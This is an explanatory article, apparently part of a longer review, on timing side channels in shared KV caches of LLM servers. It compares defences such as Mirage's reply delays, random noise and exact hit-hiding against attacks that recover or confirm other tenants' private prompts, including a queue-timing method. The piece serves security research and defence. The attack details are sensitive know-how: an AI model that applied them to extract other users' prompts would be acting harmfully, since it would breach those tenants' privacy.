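Mirage, which Yan and Zhang built on SGLang, lets all tenants share the cache and changes only the timing of replies. Someone reconstructing an unknown text has to try many continuations of the same opening. A gateway, a program between the model server and its users, therefore keeps a score for each customer and each sensitive opening. Each continuation the customer has not tried before adds 1 to the score, which then shrinks by 0.5% per second. The reply to the first continuation goes out at normal speed. A second new continuation soon afterwards raises the score to nearly 2, above the limit of 1, and Mirage begins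 to delay replies.

To choose the delay, Mirage estimates how long a miss would take for a prompt of the same length under the current load. It holds the first piece of the reply until nearly all such misses would have produced their first piece, and delays every later piece by the same amount. Delaying only the first piece would make the others pile up behind it and arrive in a revealing burst. Mirage also randomises the order of replies to several guesses at the same opening, because some servers answer requests with cached text first.

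Yan and Zhang tested Mirage on 500 invented medical consultations, using the attacks of Song and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of secrets an attack recovered, first without a defence and then with Mirage.

| Attack | DeepSeek 14B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 92.4 → 0.2 | 33.4 → 0 | 6.2 → 0 |
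| Zheng and colleagues | 59.4 → 0.4 | 34.2 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 68.8 → 0 | 81.8 → 0 | 67.6 → 0 |

Separate caches did about as well, with at most 1% of secrets recovered. A more sensitive test used classifiers to distinguish delayed hits from real misses. For classifiers given the timing of the whole reply, the AUC (0.5 for random guessing) fell from 0.99 to 0.56 on Llama. On the DeepSeek model, one classifier given only the gaps between tokens still reached 0.63.

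Mirage adds much less delay than separate caches on a busy server. Yan and Zhang had 64 tenants send prompts with the same sensitive opening to a Llama server that was close to its capacity. The median time to first token was 542 ms with no defence, 611 ms with Mirage and 1,858 ms with separate caches. Harmless traffic hardly slowed, taking 55.2 ms instead of 54.4 ms.

These results depend on telling customers apart. When a single score covered everybody, Mirage delayed 93% of ordinary requests that shared an opening, raising their time to first token from 25 to 87 ms. Separate scores removed this problem, though only in a simulation. A provider that sees all the furniture shop's customers as one account would be closer to the single-score case.

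Yan and Zhang also derive a minimum number of guesses for recovering a secret. If the secret holds H bits, the gateway answers N of the guesses without delay, each undelayed guess reveals at most one bit and each delayed guess at most δ bits, then reliable recovery needs

guesses ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

They estimate δ at about 0.06. For the random sixteen-character code from earlier, with H = 95 and N = 1, the minimum is about 1,570 guesses, compared with 95 if every guess revealed a whole bit. But whether the furniture shop uses a known template is a yes-or-no question worth at most one bit, so the first guess, which isn't delayed, can settle it. Mirage can delay first guesses too, but then ordinary users also wait longer. In one test, the first token of a sensitive reply took 417 ms instead of 150 ms.

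### Where the saved time goes

A delay scheme can make the reply to a test request look like a cache miss, but the server has still done less work. Sun and Xiao traced where the saved time goes. The common engines work in steps, each with a fixed token budget, and start the next step immediately if any work is waiting. When a cache hit removes 1,000 tokens of work, every request behind it in the queue moves forward by the full 1,000 tokens.

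An observer can therefore send other requests with unrelated text alongside the test request and watch when they finish. Delaying the reply to the test request does not prevent this. On an idle vLLM server, a cache hit on only 16 tokens hardly affected the test request's own start time, so timing that request gave an advantage of 0.07, while timing the requests behind it gave 0.987.

To test the method under load, Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud on a server running Llama 3.1 8B. At up to half the server's capacity, a single test detected texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. The start time of the test request never gave an advantage above 0.19 for the 1,024-token text under this load. An earlier version of the method had an advantage of only 0.50 on the shortest text, even with no other traffic. Sun and Xiao corrected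 the design, reran the experiment, and then repeated it with every setting fixed in advance.

Abu Bakar and Pennas and colleagues found that heavy traffic weakens the signal, but they timed only the test request. A defence that relaxes when servers are busy may therefore do so while the leak is still strong.

The method works best when no other customer's request joins the queue during a short interval, and it fails if the text has left the cache. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage varied between 0.66 and 0.98 and was lowest when the cache was nearly full. With four servers behind a router that groups similar prompts, the advantage fell to between 0.60 and 0.71 for 1,024-token texts. When the router ignored the cache, a single test seldom reached the right server, and the advantage was 0.11 or less. The researchers tested only their own servers, not any commercial service.

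A positive reading was still strong evidence, because the false-alarm rate was below 0.61%. If one candidate text in 100 is in the cache, a positive reading is right at least 62% of the time.

Sun and Xiao then simulated a perfect version of the defence, in which the test request looks like a cache miss in every respect but the server schedules its work as before. The requests behind the hit still gave an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on both vLLM and SGLang.

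Adding random delays to every reply does not work well either. *Governing the KV Cache* had found that noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms nearly stopped one known attack in its simulation. But with the same noise on an idle server, the queued requests still gave an advantage of about 0.99 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more. An observer can average several replies from a single test instead of repeating the test, which could disturb the cache. If a hit makes the requests behind it finish 68 ms earlier and the server itself adds negligible noise, Sun and Xiao's formula shows that 20 ms of added noise leaves an advantage of at least 0.77 from comparing one pair of replies and more than 0.99 from comparing averages over eight pairs. Cutting the measured advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply.

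Selective sharing does not change the timing, so anything the system classes as safe stays detectable. This includes retrieved documents, and the choice of document can reveal what the customer asked. In one test, an observer who knew when somebody would ask a question correctly identified the retrieved passage from four candidates in 85 to 97% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

CacheSolidarity failed on the first hit between tenants, which its design does not protect. That hit gave an advantage of about 0.98, even with protection permanently on. The flags opened a second channel because the server places them according to what the victim sent. An observer could detect a flag's effect on a later request with an advantage of at least 0.97.

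### Any visible benefit is a signal

The failures have a common cause, which Sun and Xiao turn into a theorem. Suppose that no observer within ordinary rate limits can tell whether one account's copy of a text is in the cache with an advantage above ε. Suppose also that k other accounts have sent a text that a particular tenant uses. If all k accounts had sent fresh text instead, the tenant's whole view of the service would differ by at most kε in total variation. Now let the tenant put a value on what it sees, such as the average waiting time, on a scale with a range of R. The average benefit it gets from the other accounts' copies then obeys

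benefit ≤ R × k × ε

The proof replaces one account's copy at a time. If a replacement changed the tenant's view by more than ε, the tenant could act as the observer and detect that copy with an advantage above ε, which contradicts the assumption. After k replacements, the tenant no longer shares the text with anyone and gets no saving from it. The k changes, each at most ε, therefore account for the whole saving.

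Suppose five other clients of the consultancy use the same template as the furniture shop, and requests time out after two seconds. If the provider allows an advantage of 0.001, sharing can save the shop at most 2,000 × 5 × 0.001 = 10 ms on average. Reusing the template would save about half a second, so the provider would have to allow an advantage of at least 0.05 to pass on the full saving. If it allows no leakage, the shop gains nothing from the other clients' copies.

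The bound loosens as more accounts share a text. With 1,000 other accounts and the same ε of 0.001, it permits a saving of two seconds, which is no restriction. The theorem therefore does not rule out a scheme that shares very common public text with little leakage per account, though it does not show how to build one. For private system prompts, even a modest saving requires a noticeable leak.

The result assumes that the observer has no access to the accounts that share text, and that the lengths of those accounts' replies are fixed. The accounts' later requests may depend on when replies arrive and how long they are, but not on what the replies say, because that would leak the secret through behaviour. The tenant that benefits must stay within the rate limits. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could pass the saving only to larger customers. They also exclude mixture-of-experts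 models from their theorems, since the content of a text can affect how long those models take. Even so, queued requests gave an advantage of at least 0.948 on the one such model they tested.

### Hiding hits exactly

A provider can hide cache hits completely if it keeps the savings to itself. In the design that Sun and Xiao prove secure, the server runs a simulated copy of its own scheduler, which treats every hit on another tenant's text as a miss. The real server skips the cached work but waits until the simulated step ends. It releases replies, error messages, usage records and bills only at the simulated times. Tenants therefore can't detect hits on each other's text, but they don't get faster replies from them either. The provider gains idle processor time, which it can use to save energy or run its own work.

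The proof covers a single server with exact timers. It also requires that a reply never depend on which other requests the server processes alongside it, a condition that the tested version of vLLM does not meet. Changes in processor speed can also reveal a cache hit. In one small experiment, the processor ran faster after the idle time that a hit leaves, and this alone gave an advantage of 0.98 when the schedule had no safety margin.

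Padding adds delay mainly because the server doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. To be safe, it has to extend every step that might contain a hit to the longest plausible duration. Suppose a step takes 156 ms, with an uncertainty of 1 ms, and a hit on 1,024 tokens saves 68 ms. After 68 such steps, or about 11 seconds, the added delay equals the time saved by one hit, and it keeps growing. Sun and Xiao estimate that this point comes after 0.4 to 50 seconds, and later if the provider can predict its own timing more accurately.

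### Whether the result applies to Mirage

Yan and Zhang report that Mirage reduces three attacks almost to guesswork, while Sun and Xiao argue that a whole class of delay schemes fails. Sun and Xiao's list of published defences does not include Mirage, but Mirage fits their description of the class because it leaves the engine's scheduler unchanged and acts only at the gateway. Yan and Zhang count it as an advantage that the processor can move on to other requests at full speed, but those requests carry the signal. If they contain unrelated text, they do not count as guesses at the sensitive opening, so under Mirage's rules they should leave the gateway as soon as they are ready.

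Mirage also cannot hide a test request better than the perfect version in Sun and Xiao's experiment, which still left an advantage of at least 0.96. The prediction that Mirage leaks through the queue is therefore well supported, but neither team has measured the leak. Most of Mirage's security tests ran one request at a time, and another set, which ran 16 at once, examined only the replies to the guesses. A provider could make Mirage treat all traffic as sensitive, which would also delay some of the other requests, but nobody has tested whether that would hide enough of the signal.

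The two sets of measurements are compatible because they concern different tasks. The attacks on Mirage were attempts to recover unknown text through many guesses. The queue method lets an observer confirm a text they already have, and Sun and Xiao do not claim that it can reconstruct a prompt token by token. Mirage may therefore still obstruct a rival who has never seen the furniture shop's instructions, but it gives the shop little protection against the consultancy, whose first guess passes without delay.

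### What separation costs

Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each trust domain, a group of users who may safely learn what the others have sent. Pennas and colleagues, although they built an alternative, also call full separation the only reliable choice when no leak is acceptable. Separation prevents more reuse of cached work when different domains have more text in common. Chu and colleagues measured how much cached work users could reuse from their own earlier requests and from other people's.

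| Collection of prompts | Reuse from the same user (%) | Reuse from other users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations | 7.1 | 25.5 |
| Conversations with many turns | 31.5 | 9.5 |
| Prompts for many different tasks | 0 | 63.1 |

Separating every user gives up the reuse shown in the right-hand column. Little is lost in long conversations, where people mostly repeat their own earlier text, but the last collection loses all its reuse. In the same study, separation increased the time to first token by 2 to 9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8 to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter model. Yan and Zhang measured an increase of about 45% on their largest model at moderate load, and the delay more than tripled near the Llama server's capacity. In the most extreme case, Wu and colleagues found in their work on CachePrune that recomputing a whole 10,000-token prompt took up to 14 times as long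 as reusing it.

These figures are for a cache that treats each user as a separate domain, which is stricter than an operator needs to protect its system prompt. If the furniture shop uses one salt for its whole account, it loses only the reuse of cached text it shares with other operators. If six clients use the consultancy's template, the server processes and stores it six times instead of once. At about half a second per copy, the five extra copies add less than three seconds of processing each time the stored copies expire.
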